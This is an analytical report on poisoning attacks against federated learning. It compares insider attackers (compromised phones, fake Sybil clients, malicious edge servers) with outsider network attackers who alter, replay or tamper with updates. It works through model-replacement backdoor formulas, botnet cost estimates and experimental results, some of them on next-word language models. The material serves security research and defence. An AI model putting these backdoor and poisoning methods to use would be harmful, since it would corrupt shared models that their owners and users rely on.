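# Insider and outsider threat models for poisoning federated learning

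## Federated learning and the parts of a threat model

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices or inside many separate organisations. Each participant, or client, trains the current model on its own data and sends back only an update, which contains either the new values of the model's parameters or the changes to them. A central server, the aggregator, combines the updates into a new global model and sends it out for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private or too large to upload. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its QuickType keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems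 in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) also lists proposed uses in reinsurance, drug discovery and mining health records.

Because the training data stays on the devices, the aggregator has little to check an update against. It receives a long vector of numbers (even a modest image classifier in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 parameters) and cannot rerun the training that supposedly produced them. An attacker who can falsify some of the updates can therefore damage the shared model or teach it something its owners do not want, which is called poisoning. The attacker may be on a participating device or on the network between the device and the aggregator. A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

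### One training round

Avent and colleagues describe training as a loop of five steps, which for a model on phones typically runs between 500 and 10,000 times.

1. The aggregator selects clients from those that meet its conditions. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model, together with a training program.
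3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means several passes of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.
4. The clients send their updates, and the aggregator collects them, perhaps dropping the slowest.
5. The aggregator applies the combined update to the global model.

In the original algorithm the combination is a weighted average. Write wₜ for the global model at round t, vₖ for the model that client k has after local training, nₖ for the number of training examples on client k, and n for the number on all participating clients together. Then

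wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · vₖ

so that a client with twice the data counts twice as much. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, rewrote the equally weighted version in terms of changes to the model. If Δₖ = vₖ − wₜ is what client k's training changed, and m clients take part, then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / m) · Σₖ Δₖ

where η is a learning rate that the aggregator chooses. Setting η = 1 gives back the plain average.

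The second form shows the effect of tampering directly. If one update arrives as Δₖ + z instead of Δₖ, the new global model shifts by (η / m) · z. Averaging over a hundred clients shrinks the alteration a hundredfold, but the formula doesn't limit the size of z, so one compromised participant can move a plain mean arbitrarily far, as Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*. Robust aggregation rules exist to limit this effect. The weighted form has a further weakness if the aggregator trusts the nₖ each client reports. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list clients that train on a small dataset but claim it is a large one to collect rewards. The same lie would give a poisoner's update extra weight.

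An update can go wrong at several points in the loop. Before training, somebody can change the client's data. During training, whoever controls the client can change the loss function, the learning rate, the batch size or the number of passes. After training, the client can discard the honest result and send something else. An attacker on the network path may also be able to change the update in transit. If the client downloads an altered global model or training program, it can follow its instructions correctly and still return the wrong result. All of these produce a false update, which is one that reaches the aggregator but differs from what honest training on the client would have produced and sent. Finally, somebody could tamper with the sum directly at the aggregator.

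### A few organisations or many phones

The effect of one false update depends heavily on who the clients are. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo training, among organisations such as hospitals or banks, from cross-device training, among phones and other consumer hardware. In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) make much the same distinction between businesses and consumers, and add that businesses tend to have more computing power and technical skill, which a dishonest business could also use in an attack.

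A cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 clients. They are almost always available, most take part in every round, and the aggregator can address each one individually. A cross-device federation has a million to ten billion devices. The aggregator picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round and expects 5% or more of those to drop out before finishing. The aggregator generally cannot select a particular device again, so it cannot compare a phone's update with the one that phone sent last week.

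If a run samples 1,000 of 100 million phones in each of 5,000 rounds, all within those ranges, it has five million places, and any given phone has roughly a 5% chance of taking part even once. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. Percentages can hide this difference. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes work on an attack in which the attacker holds 10% to 40% of the clients, which would be one to four of the hospitals or 10 to 40 million of the phones.

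### What the attacker changes, and to what end

Data poisoning means corrupting a client's training data so that ordinary training yields a harmful update. In the standard example, the attacker relabels every handwritten 1 as a 7. If a process certifies the labels, the attacker can leave them unchanged and make imperceptible changes to the examples instead, which is called clean-label poisoning. Model poisoning means altering the update itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as control over the model and its parameters, and counts sending malicious local updates as one form of that control.

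Poisoned data has an effect only by changing the update, so every data poisoning attack is, in its result, also model poisoning. It is much less clear that data poisoning can achieve everything model poisoning can. An attacker who writes the update directly can aim for the exact effect they want, while one who can only edit data has to find examples that push training in that direction, and such examples may not exist. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. They also note that far more clients may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially among phones. It is presumably easier to type bad text into a phone's keyboard than to rewrite the software that learns from it. Some authors deliberately assume the weaker attacker. *PCDM* (2026), an attack that uses a generative model to fabricate poisoned examples, assumes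 an attacker who can change the datasets of the clients they control but not the training process.

The attacker's goal is separate from the method. An untargeted attack aims to reduce the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. A targeted attack aims to change the model's behaviour on a small set of inputs without changing its behaviour on the rest. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds. In one version, it does so only when the picture contains a small visual mark, called the trigger, which the attacker must later get into the pictures given to the trained model. In another, called a "semantic backdoor", the model mislabels all green cars, so the attacker doesn't need to alter its inputs.

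Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Vassilev and colleagues reserve "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger pattern and "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few chosen samples. Targeted and untargeted attacks can also overlap, since an attack on a feature that occurs in every test image is untargeted in effect, whatever the attacker intended. The distinction still matters for detection, because an untargeted attack causes a measurable drop in overall accuracy, whereas a model with a well-made backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

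### What a threat model has to state

Besides the goal, a threat model has to say what the attacker knows, what they can do, how many clients they affect and for how long. Avent and colleagues offer a table of capabilities with five dimensions, which they say is not complete:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Data poisoning; model poisoning; evasion, which alters the inputs to the finished model |
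| Model inspection | No view of the parameters (black box); an out-of-date copy (stale white box); the current parameters (white box) |
| Participant collusion | None; between clients in different rounds; between clients in the same round |
| Participation rate | From a single round to every round |
| Adaptability | Static, with all choices made before the attack begins; dynamic, with changes as training goes on |

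The last two rows together describe persistence, and they depend on each other. An attacker who controls a hospital in every round can watch how the global model responds and adjust, which an attacker with one phone for one round cannot do.

The row on model inspection covers only part of what an attacker may know. Every client receives the global model, so a malicious client usually counts as a white-box attacker in Avent and colleagues' terms. Vassilev and colleagues use "white box" for full knowledge of the system, including training data, and under that definition the same client is only a grey-box attacker: it knows the model but not the other clients' data. The success of a poisoning attack also often depends on whether the attacker can see the honest clients' updates and whether they know the aggregator's rule for combining updates. An attacker who sees the honest updates can match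 their size and spread to avoid standing out. In *XFED* (2026), the attacker has neither kind of knowledge. They see only their own device's data and training code and the global models that arrive each round, and the compromised devices do not communicate. *FLAegis* (2025) lets malicious clients who poison the model see one another's updates but not those of honest clients.

The table has no row for the number of clients. Avent and colleagues treat the fraction of clients that an attacker could plausibly compromise as an open question. There may be no general answer, since the clients could be ten hospitals or 100 million phones.

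The table also has no row for how the attacker came to influence the updates, whether through a device or through the network. "Attack vector" in the table means the choice between poisoning data and poisoning the model, but elsewhere in security the phrase often means the attacker's way in. This report calls the way in the "route".

### Insiders and outsiders

In this literature, the words "insider" and "outsider" don't reliably identify the attacker's route, because authors disagree on whether the aggregator is an insider and on whether an outsider can change anything.

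Lyu, Yu and Yang count both the aggregator and the participants as insiders. Their outsiders are eavesdroppers on the communication channel and users of the finished model. The longer survey by Lyu and colleagues uses the same scheme. Both surveys say that insider attacks are generally stronger or more dangerous, and both concentrate on them. For poisoning, this conclusion follows from the definition, because someone who can only listen or query a finished model cannot poison anything. It is therefore not a finding about attackers who control a network.

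The assumption that outsiders can read messages but not change them has persisted. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) and *Federated Learning* (2024) both class man-in-the-middle attacks as outsider attacks, but describe them as ways of intercepting or sniffing information. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) explicitly rules out modification, which is reasonable in a survey about privacy. *Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022) traces man-in-the-middle attacks to the communication channel, but names only malicious clients as a source of poisoning.

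In other papers, the outsider can alter updates. Avent and colleagues mention in passing that a false update could come from a corrupted client or a man-in-the-middle attack. Liang and colleagues place poisoning attackers at the client, at the server or in the channel, with the client the most common. The clearest recent example is *Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026), a system for adapting language models on small devices. Its internal attackers are Byzantine clients, meaning clients whose messages may be arbitrary, and they alter updates before sending them. Its external attacker perturbs honest updates in transit, for example over an unsecured wireless link. Usage is still not settled. P V and colleagues list interception but not alteration among the powers of an external adversary, then say in their discussion of channel attacks that a man-in-the-middle attacker can do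 both.

From here on, an insider is an attacker who controls an enrolled participant, including the credentials it uses to prove its identity to the aggregator. An outsider controls part of the communication path but no enrolled participant. A man-in-the-middle attacker is an outsider who can read or change messages between two parties who believe they are communicating directly. Someone who enrols a fake client is therefore an insider, and someone who only queries the finished model is neither. An attacker who takes over a gateway, which connects local devices to the wider network, can be either an insider or an outsider. They are an outsider if the gateway only forwards traffic, and an insider if the gateway is itself enrolled, for instance to combine the updates of nearby sensors before passing them on.

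The central aggregator is assumed to be honest, meaning that it selects clients, sends out the model and combines the updates as the protocol prescribes. Avent and colleagues also exclude a compromised aggregator, because whoever controls it can easily mount either kind of attack on the model and the detection methods look much the same as in an ordinary data centre. *FLAegis* assumes a trustworthy aggregator, while Shrestha and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious one, which follows the protocol but may inspect what it receives. Such an aggregator does not poison the model, but its ability to inspect updates gives clients a reason to hide them individually through secure aggregation, which makes false updates harder to spot.

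## Insider attacks through compromised or fake edge devices

Some insiders, such as a phone's owner or a hospital in the federation, already control a client and don't have to break into one. An attacker who doesn't control a client can infect one with malware, gain physical access to one, or rent devices that someone else has infected. They can also enrol fake clients.

### Getting control of a client

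*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to assemble a large group of compromised phones as clients. The attacker can buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which removes the operating system's restrictions on what the owner can change. They can pay for access to a botnet, a network of infected devices under remote control, as long as it is large, gives administrative access and has escaped detection. Or they can compromise a popular app, or a software kit that many apps include, and use unpatched security holes to stay on the phones. Anti-malware services look for the intrusion, and the training task changes often, so the attacker may need a skilled engineering team just to keep the malicious code working with the current app.

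In a federation of organisations, an outside attacker would have to break into a member, such as a bank or hospital, and stay there for many rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely because professionals maintain the software. Large data breaches are different, they note, because they are short and take information without changing the infrastructure. A member could also choose to cheat, but it would risk a breach of contract.

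An attacker can create fake clients without compromising anyone's device. The attacker runs the client software in emulators, programs that imitate a phone, and can run many of them on one computer. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out in *Fake or Compromised?* that emulators can also come with root access. Security researchers use the term Sybil attack when one party presents many identities to gain influence. The attacker in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) can create any number of cryptographic keys and accounts, obtain the current model and choose the update that each identity sends. The updates can be identical, or they can differ slightly to defeat similarity checks. Each identity increases the attacker's total weight in the average.

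The main obstacle to using fake clients is enrolling them. *XFED* says they take few resources to produce but are less viable where the service verifies its participants, for instance through remote attestation, in which trusted hardware signs a report about the software on a device.

### What control brings

A compromised edge device keeps its credentials, and a fake device receives valid credentials when it enrolls, so false updates from either can pass authentication. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the attacker changes the update before the device encrypts it.

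*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who fully controls one or a few participants, from their training data to the parameters they submit, and who can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the aggregator or how honest clients train.

An attacker who controls the client software can also read the current global model whenever the aggregator selects that client. Someone who only types bad text into a phone cannot, even though the phone receives the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the phone makes its predictions with a different model from the one in training, so querying the prediction model reveals nothing about the model being trained. The common assumption that every malicious client is a white-box attacker is therefore wrong.

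An insider who takes part in consecutive rounds can also work out the sum of what the others sent. They know the global model before and after the round, and they know their own update. If they also know m and η from the averaging rule, the honest updates of the previous round add up to

Σ_honest Δₖ = (m / η) · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − Δ_own

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), the attacker uses an estimate of this kind to predict what the honest clients will do next. An attacker with many clients can also draw on those clients' own updates. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), a hidden server directs all the malicious clients, collects the updates they compute before any tampering, and uses them as a sample of what honest clients are probably sending. An attacker who could also eavesdrop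 on the honest clients would have less need to guess.

### Model replacement

Averaging multiplies each update by η / m, so a single attacker normally has little influence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model replacement, in which the attacker scales up its update before averaging to cancel this factor.

Suppose one of the m clients is malicious and its controller wants the new global model to have the parameters w\*. They send

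Δ_attacker = β · (w\* − wₜ), with β = m / η

In the averaging rule wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / m) · Σₖ Δₖ, the factor η / m then cancels β:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (w\* − wₜ) + (η / m) · Σ_honest Δₖ = w\* + (η / m) · Σ_honest Δₖ

The old model has dropped out. What remains is the attacker's model plus the average contribution of the honest clients.

With m = 10 and η = 1, the boost factor β is 10. Suppose a parameter is at 0.50 and the attacker wants it at 0.80. Without boosting, the attacker would send the difference, 0.30, which would move the parameter by only 0.03. The attacker sends 3.0 instead. If the changes from the nine honest devices add up to 0.02, the new value is 0.50 + (3.0 + 0.02) / 10 = 0.802, almost exactly the target.

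This works only if the honest updates nearly cancel or are small, and both conditions are more plausible late in training. Early on, the updates may all point the same way. If each of the nine honest clients sends −0.10, the sum is −0.90 and the parameter ends up at 0.71. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect the deviations of different clients to cancel as the model converges. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, assume that the individual updates are small by then.

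If the aggregator weights clients by how many examples they hold, the formula of Sun and colleagues gives a boost of β = n / (η · n₁), where n₁ is the number of examples on the attacker's client and n is the number on all clients in the round. Overstating n₁ reduces the boost the attacker needs, which makes the attack less conspicuous. With η = 1, a client that claims to hold half of all the examples needs a boost of only 2.

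The attacker doesn't need to know β precisely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising it a little each round and measuring how well the backdoor works in the next global model. They also found that a boost too small for full replacement still gave good results. If the aggregator selects several of the attacker's clients at once, those clients have to split the boosted update between them, since two full copies would overshoot the target. The boost also makes the update unusually large, so norm clipping, which scales down oversized updates, removes much of the attack's effect.

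### What the early experiments found

Bhagoji and colleagues tested a boosted attack in a federation of ten clients, one of them malicious. All ten took part in every round, training an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes in ten classes. The attacker wanted the global model to label one sandal as a sneaker. In each round, the malicious client trained towards that wrong label and boosted the resulting update by multiplying it by ten. The global model gave the wrong label with 63% confidence in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4, and it still converged to good accuracy on other pictures.

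Ordinary data poisoning failed in the same set-up. The malicious client added up to 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to its training data, without boosting. This did not change how the global model classified the sandal, because the other nine clients outweighed the malicious one.

An aggregator that tested each update separately could easily notice the basic attack, because the malicious client's model was always more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the global model on validation data. Bhagoji and colleagues then had the attacker alternate between training for the wrong label and training to resemble an honest client. This removed the accuracy gap but slowed the attack, with confidence in the wrong label reaching only 17%, 34% and 88% over the same three steps. Using the previous round to estimate the other clients' updates recovered most of the lost speed, raising the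 figures to 47%, 89% and 100%. Repeated participation therefore helps an attacker who has to stay hidden considerably.

These results showed that one client with boosted updates can be enough to poison the model, but under conditions that favour the attacker. The malicious client was one of ten and took part in every round, and the target in most experiments was a single image. The paper also includes runs with 100 clients, 10 of them selected at random in each round.

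Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked on a larger scale. In one task, a model learned to predict the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, each acting as a client, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a certain sentence with a chosen word. After a single malicious update, the model did so almost 100% of the time, and even a fairly weak backdoor of this kind lasted for more than 20 further rounds. In longer attacks, controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, gave an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. This is roughly what chance would predict, since a group of eight clients would be sampled about once in 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more clients for a similar effect, but the paper puts the number at 400 in the introduction and at 2.5%, which would be about 2,000, in the results.

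The two groups disagreed about whose attack was more practical. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that the method of Bhagoji and colleagues needs the attacker to participate in every round and doesn't converge on large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues replied that replacing the whole model is ineffective before the model has converged. Their objection matters less if participants keep updating the model after it is deployed, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue they do, because the attacker then gets repeated chances late in training.

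Sun and colleagues included honest clients with correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, which both earlier designs had mostly left out. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attacker tried to make the model classify certain people's 7s as 1s. The backdoor worked with one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of clients. It was much less successful with one attacker every ten rounds, equivalent to 0.33%, presumably because the honest clients had nine rounds to undo its effect. Sun and colleagues concluded that success depends largely on the fraction of clients the attacker controls, and that attacks become less successful when that fraction is below about 1%.

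### How many real devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, think that attackers in practice would compromise well below 1% of clients. They estimate that in a large phone federation, attackers could plausibly compromise at most about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which needs less access. Earlier papers on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%.

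Cost is the main reason an attacker is unlikely to control a large share of devices. For an app with a billion installations, controlling 0.01% means 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, before paying any engineers. Controlling 20% would mean 200 million phones and cost $5 billion. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with a botnet that large and the staff to run it could make money more directly, such as through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage, but they could probably control the aggregator too, which falls outside the usual threat model.

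Shejwalkar and colleagues drew the two ceilings from surveys and from discussions among specialists. The ceilings are not measurements, and the researchers don't present them as such.

 The figures also leave out fake clients, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production service already keeps Sybil attackers out.

At these rates, poisoning did little damage in their experiments to federations that use robust aggregation. Even with 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. They also report that plain averaging resists poisoning well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, model poisoning at 0.01% reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%. For the same attack on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the paper gives a loss of 10 points in the introduction but about 2 points in the results section.

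The claim about plain averaging seems weaker than the one about robust rules, for two reasons. First, Shejwalkar and colleagues sampled only 25 to 50 clients per round in their experiments. At a compromise rate of 0.01% and 50 clients per round, a malicious client turns up about once in 200 rounds. With 5,000 clients per round, the upper end of the production range, at least one would turn up in about 39% of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a single such client stops a model trained with plain averaging from learning any further. Second, they score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, so a model that trained well for hundreds of rounds before an attacker wrecked it would still get a good score. That is reasonable if the operator keeps old versions and notices the damage, but it doesn't measure whether the model survives the attack.

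The ceilings date from 2021, and they should rise if attacks become cheaper. AI tools for finding and exploiting software flaws would presumably reduce the cost of breaking in and of keeping the malicious code up to date, but not the price of a phone. This effect is inferred, not measured. The conclusion about robust rules should still hold if the ceilings rise somewhat. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran model poisoning at 0.1%, ten times their ceiling, for 5,000 rounds. Two of the three robust rules they tested were unaffected, and the third, norm clipping, lost less than 5 points.

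### Fake clients and hybrid attacks

Many attack papers still assume much higher rates, and fake clients are one way to justify them. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, or a sixth of the total. According to earlier work cited in *XFED*, a successful attack typically requires control of about 20% of clients. *XFED* treats this as a reason to doubt attacks that depend on compromising so many.

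Mozaffari and colleagues argue that the literature has split into two camps that describe different systems. One assumes that the attacker compromises under 1% of the real clients, which suits well-protected services such as Gboard or Siri. The other assumes that the attacker adds enough fake clients to make up more than 10% of the total, which is plausible only where enrolment is lax, for example in applications built on third-party software. Compromising a real client costs more than creating a fake one, but it gives the attacker real data, which fake clients lack and which helps in crafting updates that resemble honest ones.

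Their hybrid attack combines compromised and fake clients. The attacker compromises a few real clients, copies their data and uses it to train a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to produce examples similar to its training data. The attacker then gives the synthetic examples to many fake clients and uses them to estimate what honest updates look like. Finally, the attacker makes the malicious updates as different from the honest ones as possible without the aggregation rule rejecting them.

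The cost estimate assumes that a botnet owner rents out infected devices, such as cameras or routers, for $1 each, and that one in a hundred has the target application installed. To get 100 real clients, the attacker must rent 10,000 devices for $10,000. A fake client can run on any device, so 112 fake clients cost $112. A hybrid attack needs 500 devices to get five real clients, and some of the remaining devices can host the fake ones.

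Mozaffari and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and sampled 25 per round for 2,000 rounds. The table shows the model's best accuracy (%) when the attacker controls 10% of all clients. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging, and Multi-Krum averages the updates that lie closest together.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | 112 fakes ($112) | 1 real, 110 fakes ($111) | 5 real, 106 fakes ($500) | 100 real ($10,000) |
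|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1 | 49.0 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4 | 82.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 | 34.2 |

With five victims, the hybrid attack does almost as much damage as compromising 100 clients. Its advantage over fakes alone is largest under Multi-Krum, which filters out nearly all the effect of fakes that have no data. When the fakes reused the five victims' original pictures instead of using a generative model, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by only 6.5 points rather than 47.8, because the resulting updates were too similar to one another. The attack needed little data. The single victim in the smallest hybrid attack had one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes.

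There are several reasons not to take the table as a forecast. The fake clients without data used a cruder attack than the others, so the gap between the columns doesn't come from the data alone. The last column assumes that 10% of real clients are compromised, far more than the 1% that Mozaffari and colleagues themselves consider typical. The damage depends heavily on the task. On FEMNIST, with 3,400 clients and the median rule, fakes at the 10% level reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 81.8%, while 340 compromised clients reduced it to 78.3%. Most importantly, the low prices apply only if the service admits the fakes. If it does, a ceiling based on the cost of breaking into phones is a poor guide to how much of the federation an attacker can control.

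### When the compromised node reports for many clients

An attacker can also gain a large share of the influence by compromising a single edge server in hierarchical federated learning. *SHFL* (2024) describes the usual three levels: small devices train the model, edge servers combine the devices' updates, and a cloud server combines the results. In the scheme of *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024), the edge servers also pass the global model down to the clients and select which clients in their area take part.

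Gouge (2025), in *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, argues that the extra level of aggregation makes attacks harder because a malicious client has to influence a whole group before it can influence the global model. With plain averaging, this protection is doubtful. If both levels weight updates by the number of examples and each combines them once per round, a client's share of its group multiplied by the group's share of the total equals the client's share without the middle level, so the same boosted update would work. Gouge acknowledges that the middle level hides the attacker, because the central aggregator no longer sees individual updates.

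Gouge's attackers are clients. The effects of a malicious edge server must be inferred from the averaging rule and the server's role, but most of them follow fairly directly. Suppose 1,000 clients with equal amounts of data all take part, divided equally among 20 edge servers. With η = 1, a compromised client has a thousandth of the weight and must boost its update by a factor of 1,000 to replace the model, while a compromised edge server has a twentieth of the weight and needs a boost of only 20. The attacker gets the influence of 50 clients without compromising any of them, so counting compromised devices badly understates the threat.

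An attacker who controls an edge server can also see the individual updates of 50 honest clients, unless secure aggregation hides them, and so doesn't have to estimate what honest training looks like. The attacker can leave out clients whose updates would weaken the attack, or send clients an altered global model so that honest training produces a harmful result. Robust aggregation at the edge doesn't protect that group, since the attacker runs it. The central aggregator can still compare the 20 combined updates, but it has far fewer to compare than if clients reported to it directly, and it can't see what went into them.

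Gouge's defence may also flag the wrong participants. It looks for suspicious group updates, then scores each client by how often that client appears in suspicious groups. If the edge server is malicious, the clients that report to it would get bad scores, and the aggregator could exclude honest devices while the attacker stays in place.

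## Outsider attacks that alter updates on the way to the aggregator

An outsider can influence the model only through the messages between the clients and the aggregator. The damage they can do depends on how many clients' messages they can reach and what protects those messages.

### Where an outsider can sit

A client may connect to the aggregator directly or through a chain of relays, and the last link to the client is often wireless. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) describe several places along this path where an attacker could interfere in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*. They note that whoever runs the training usually doesn't control the network it runs over.

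An attacker near a client can interfere with its wireless link. The attack only reaches clients within radio range, so targeting clients spread over a wide area would take significant resources. The attack would be almost useless against phones, since the aggregator may never select the ones nearby. It is a more serious threat to a hospital that takes part in every round, or to a group of sensors that all report over one wireless link.

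Routers are harder to compromise, but one router may carry the traffic of many clients. Relays are slightly easier targets because they are typically ordinary computers. The number of clients behind each relay depends on the size of the relay service. Sometimes an encrypted connection ends at the relay, which then opens a new one to the aggregator. Whoever controls such a relay can read and change the messages, even though both connections are encrypted.

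An attacker can also divert traffic to a network they already control. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can redirect traffic meant for someone else. If the announcement covers the aggregator's addresses, the attacker may receive updates from clients in many places. A government with power over the local network provider may not need to divert traffic. Severi and colleagues suggest that such a government could use its access to censor a word-prediction model, especially in a minority language.

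Suppose a network provider carries the traffic of 2% of the 100 million phones in a federation, and the aggregator samples 1,000 phones per round. About 20 updates cross the provider's network in every round. An insider with 0.01% of the phones, the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning, would contribute about one update every ten rounds. An attacker on the aggregator's own internet connection could reach every client. Ceilings based on the cost of compromising devices therefore don't apply to outsiders, whose main obstacle is cryptography.

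### What an outsider can do to a message

Nita-Rotaru (2023), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, a talk based on the same work, lists modifying, injecting, replaying and dropping messages as network attacks. Dropping works even against well-protected traffic. The others require a gap in the protection, and so does reading:

| Power | What the attacker does | What must be missing or broken |
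|---|---|---|
| Reading | Copies updates or the global model | Encryption |
| Adding | Shifts an update, perhaps without being able to read it | Authentication of the message's contents |
| Replacing | Substitutes an update of their own | Authentication of the contents and the sender |
| Replaying | Sends a genuine old update again | A check that the update belongs to the current round |
| Changing the broadcast | Alters the global model before clients receive it | Authentication of the aggregator's messages by the clients |

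Authentication here means attaching a short tag, such as a digital signature, that only the holder of a secret key can compute. If anyone changes the message, the tag no longer matches.

Reading a message doesn't poison the model, but it makes other attacks more effective. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attacker who uses a radio to overhear the global model and some of the honest clients' updates, then crafts a malicious update from them. This attacker is an insider who also eavesdrops, because they submit the update as a participant and state how much training data they claim to have.

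An outsider who can both read and replace messages could be more precise than the insiders who attempt model replacement. Those insiders have to hope that the honest updates nearly cancel. An outsider who reads all the other updates in a round before forwarding the last one can cancel them exactly:

Δ_false = (m / η) · (w\* − wₜ) − Σ_others Δₖ

In the earlier example with ten clients, nine honest updates of −0.10 left the insider's parameter at 0.71 instead of the intended 0.80. An outsider who sees these updates could send 3.9 instead of 3.0, which would make the parameter 0.50 + (3.9 − 0.9) / 10 = 0.80. This result is calculated from the averaging rule, not measured in an experiment. The attacker would have to see every update, know m and η, and forward the last message before the aggregator's deadline. Severi and colleagues don't expect completely unencrypted federations in practice.

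Adding to an update is less powerful but may be harder to notice, because the honest client's own contribution remains underneath.

Nita-Rotaru points out that cryptography can prevent an attacker from modifying or injecting updates, and that an attacker has to keep interfering because training is iterative. Persistence seems less necessary for inserting a backdoor than for dropping messages, since a single malicious update was enough to insert a backdoor in experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

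### Replaying old updates

A signature proves who produced a message but not when they sent it. An attacker who has recorded a correctly signed update can send it again in a later round, and the signature will still be valid. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) therefore requires signatures to cover the session identifier and round number as well as the update. This also prevents mix-and-match attacks, in which an attacker combines genuine messages from different rounds or sessions.

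The attacker can replay recordings without being able to read them, but can then choose among them only by sender and time. If clients send complete models, an old message pulls the average back towards an earlier state. Suppose a parameter has risen from 0.20 to 0.80 during training, and ten equally weighted clients now all send 0.80. If the attacker replaces five of these messages with recordings from the start of training, the average falls to 0.50. If clients send only changes, the recordings repeat early adjustments and can push the parameter past its proper value.

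*LiteChain* (2025), a blockchain system for federated learning on edge networks, includes simulations of replay attacks in which enrolled devices resubmit old models to collect rewards. With 50 and 300 devices and an attack rate of 0.5, the stale models had a notable effect on convergence. Because the attackers were enrolled devices, the simulations are evidence of the harm from stale updates but not of how easily an outsider could send them. *LiteChain* detects duplicates by checking identifiers and timestamps. This works against an outsider only if the authentication tag also covers the timestamp, because otherwise the attacker can change the timestamp.

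### Changing the global model on its way down

Clients can hardly tell whether the global model they receive is the right one. *No More Guessing* (2026) concerns a malicious aggregator that tries to reconstruct clients' training data. The clients in that paper apply the parameters they receive without verifying them. An outsider could also exploit this if clients don't authenticate the aggregator's messages. Authenticating the clients' updates would not help, because each client would train correctly from the wrong model and sign the result itself.

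What comes back depends on the form of the update. Suppose the outsider changes wₜ to wₜ + d. A client that returns its complete model sends back most of d, except for whatever its training has corrected. A client that returns only its change subtracts the model it received, so d cancels. The aggregator then gets only the effect of the wrong starting point on training, which can point the opposite way. For a model with one parameter v and the loss ½(v − c)², where c is the value that best fits the client's data, a single gradient step of size α gives

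Δₖ = α · (c − wₜ − d) = α · (c − wₜ) − α · d

With α = 0.1 and d = 2, the update is 0.2 lower than it should be, because the client's training has corrected an error that the aggregator's copy of the model never had. Neural networks respond less predictably, so a specific backdoor would probably be harder to insert this way than by editing the update, though disrupting training requires much less precision.

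An attacker at one point on the network may be able to alter the model sent to every client whose traffic passes through that point. An attacker who can also change the training program sent with the model can decide what those clients compute. This gives the attacker much of an insider's power without breaking into any device.

### Why encryption alone may not protect an update

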